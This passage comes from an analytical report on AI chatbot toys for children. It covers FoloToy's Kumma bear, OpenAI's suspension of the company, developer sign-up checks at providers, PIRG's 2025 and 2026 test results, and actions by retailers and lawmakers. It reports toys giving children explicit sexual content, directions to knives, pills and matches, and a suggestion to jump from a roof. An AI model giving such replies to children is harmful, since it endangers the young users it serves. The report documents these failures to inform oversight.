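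A default general filter would probably have caught some of the explicit sexual content, but it would not have caught the directions to the knives, which are harmless in a cooking app. Monitoring has the same limit, because a frank answer about sex may break no rule in a product for adults. OpenAI could have dealt with both problems by asking new customers whether they were building for children and giving those who said yes a stricter model or stricter filters.

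Murray and colleagues note that American law limits lead in children's toys to 100 parts per million, but no comparable standard covered what a toy says to a child. The AI laws that might apply to these toys, such as California's law on companion chatbots, were not yet in force.

#### Suspension and return

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within about a week of PIRG's report, saying the company had broken its policies (OPB, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*, 2025). FoloToy took its toys off sale. It then said on its website that Kumma ran on Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to AFP. If that was true, the suspension did little more than make FoloToy switch suppliers.

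Sales resumed before the end of November. FoloToy said it had spent a week on review and testing and had strengthened its moderation and child-safety rules. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* treats this as suspiciously quick, but a week is not obviously too short, since many of the exercises in Singapore's testing pilot took 50 to 100 hours. The haste is more worrying because the Christmas season gave FoloToy a strong reason to finish on time.

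Accounts differ on whether OpenAI restored FoloToy's access. Landymore inferred that it had, because the menu for choosing Kumma's model now included two versions of GPT-5.1. Neither company answered his questions. In March 2026, OpenAI told PIRG that access was still revoked, but FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. FoloToy may have been advertising a model it did not use, or using OpenAI's models through another account or company. Outsiders would need records from one of the two companies to settle this.

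The Alilo Smart AI Bunny also gave sexually explicit replies when PIRG tested it in December 2025. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that OpenAI had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no traffic from Alilo's domain. A provider can suspend only customers it can identify, so if a toy maker buys access through a contractor or reseller, the provider may have to find out which traffic comes from the toy or else suspend the intermediary and all its other customers.

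#### What providers ask toy makers

Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that PIRG next tested the providers by signing up as a developer with OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. The first four asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how PIRG would use the models and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

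One sign-up attempt is stronger evidence about a provider's procedure than one conversation is about a toy, because a provider asks every new customer much the same questions. But the attempt does not show what the provider checks later. OpenAI told PIRG that it runs classifiers on its services to help protect minors, and a real toy with thousands of users might attract attention that a quick experiment would not.

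Developers can also easily lie in answer to a question at sign-up. The question would still have been useful with Kumma, because a company that openly sells teddy bears has little reason to lie about it, and the provider would have had a list of products to test. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, told Landymore that an AI company should at least want such a list.

Written bans had limited effect without these checks. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys advertised as running on Gemini. Google should have known about one of the companies, Miko, because it had published a case study on it. The case study seems to imply that Gemini helps provide the safeguards in Miko's products. *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* counts more than two dozen toys advertised as using leading models. Advertising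 is weak evidence of what a toy runs on, as FoloToy's claims about GPT-5.1 illustrate.

#### The toys a year later

PIRG tested seven AI toys for its November 2026 report, which Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) summarises. A dash in the table means the accounts of PIRG's tests give no result.

| Toy | 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
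| Kumma | Explicit sexual content in long chats; directions to knives, pills and matches | Cut off inappropriate conversations, including long ones |
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | Explicit sexual content | Explicit sexual content; directions to knives, bleach and batteries |
| GoLabs AI Panda | – | Explicit sexual content; ten places to look for knives; how to light a match |
| Curio's Grok | Refused most dangerous questions | Listened to nearby conversations whenever it was on |
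| Miko 3 | Directions to matches and plastic bags | – |
| Ropet Kamomo | – | Listened whenever it was on; took photos in a mode meant to prevent them |

Kumma's improvement indicates that a small toy maker can fix such faults. But FoloToy changed its own safeguards and the available models at about the same time, so it is unclear which change fixed them. Alilo had also promised a rigorous review after the first test, but its bunny failed again. Publicity can make a company act, but someone has to repeat the test to find out whether the action worked.

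Other testers found similar problems. Common Sense Media (2026), an American non-profit that reviews media for families, rated the toys Grem, Bondu and Miko 3 unacceptable. When a tester posing as a child asked Miko 3 for a good place to jump from, it suggested a roof or a window and added a warning to be safe, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026). Tangermann's *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (2026) reports that NBC News got a plush cat to describe historical atrocities in graphic detail.

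Shops acted before most lawmakers did. Belsky (2026) reports in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's withdrew the toys PIRG had flagged. According to Giella (2026) in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, by early December Amazon had removed many more and required brands to get approval before selling AI toys. Amazon has not explained how it will decide which ones to approve. A large shop is well placed to demand test results, because it can see that a product is a toy and the maker needs the shop's customers. But such demands would not have stopped Kumma in 2025, because FoloToy sold the bear through its own website.

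Lawmakers have begun to respond. In March 2026, a group of US senators asked the Federal Trade Commission to act on AI toys under existing law, including children's online privacy law, according to Senator Duckworth's office (2026). *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards* (toynews-online.biz, 2026) reports that California will pause sales of AI chatbot toys for children under 16 from 1 January 2027.

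A ban of this kind could have kept Kumma off the California market, depending on how the law identified a children's toy. FoloToy gave no age range for the bear. Daily Voice reports that many Amazon listings promoted AI toys for children as young as three while giving an age setting of 16 to 18. If the law relied on the maker's stated age, a company could avoid the ban by changing the age in its listing.

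### Why these findings are not failure rates

In November 2026, PIRG found explicit sexual content in two of seven AI toys. PIRG chose which toys to buy and included some that had failed before, so the seven were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the true share of AI toys with such content could plausibly have been anywhere from 4% to 71%.

The replies within a test are not typical either. Carley (2026) reports in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* that Common Sense Media found more than a quarter of the toys' responses unsuitable for children, but its testers deliberately asked about risky subjects. If one in a thousand of a child's questions resembled theirs, and a quarter of those got an unsuitable answer, the child would hear one unsuitable answer in every 4,000. A child who often asked about risky subjects would hear many more, and nobody has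 published how often children ask about them.

Incidents are even harder to count. Someone has to notice the fault, connect it with the product and report it, and the report usually omits how many conversations went well. Kumma's replies were easy to recognise as wrong, and so was Tessa's diet advice once an expert saw it. But an applicant who gets 54 points instead of 71 from a hiring tool sees neither score. The lack of a similar public case involving a small company's hiring tool is therefore poor evidence that such tools are fair.

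A single conversation in an audit can disprove an absolute claim, though no number of good conversations could prove it. Curio tells parents in its app that its toys do not discuss violence, but its toy rocket talked about the glory of dying in battle in Norse mythology. The reply was mild, but it showed that the promise was too broad.

Audits also reveal little about what a company did before launch. In *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, Mortimer (2026) counted at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing. Some of their makers may have tested them without publishing the results. Cross said in a statement published by Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, that outsiders have "practically no idea" how companies test AI toys, but that makers could easily have spotted many of the faults PIRG found. Kumma's answer about the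 knives supports that second point. It also fits what developers say about their priorities, since a toy that chats fluently for an hour would pass most tests of quality.

To estimate a real failure rate, researchers would need to test a random sample of products with prompts that resemble ordinary use. In most countries, nobody has a list of products to sample from. China's regulator has a list of the apps it registers. Model providers could compile another from their customer records, but only if they asked customers what they were building.
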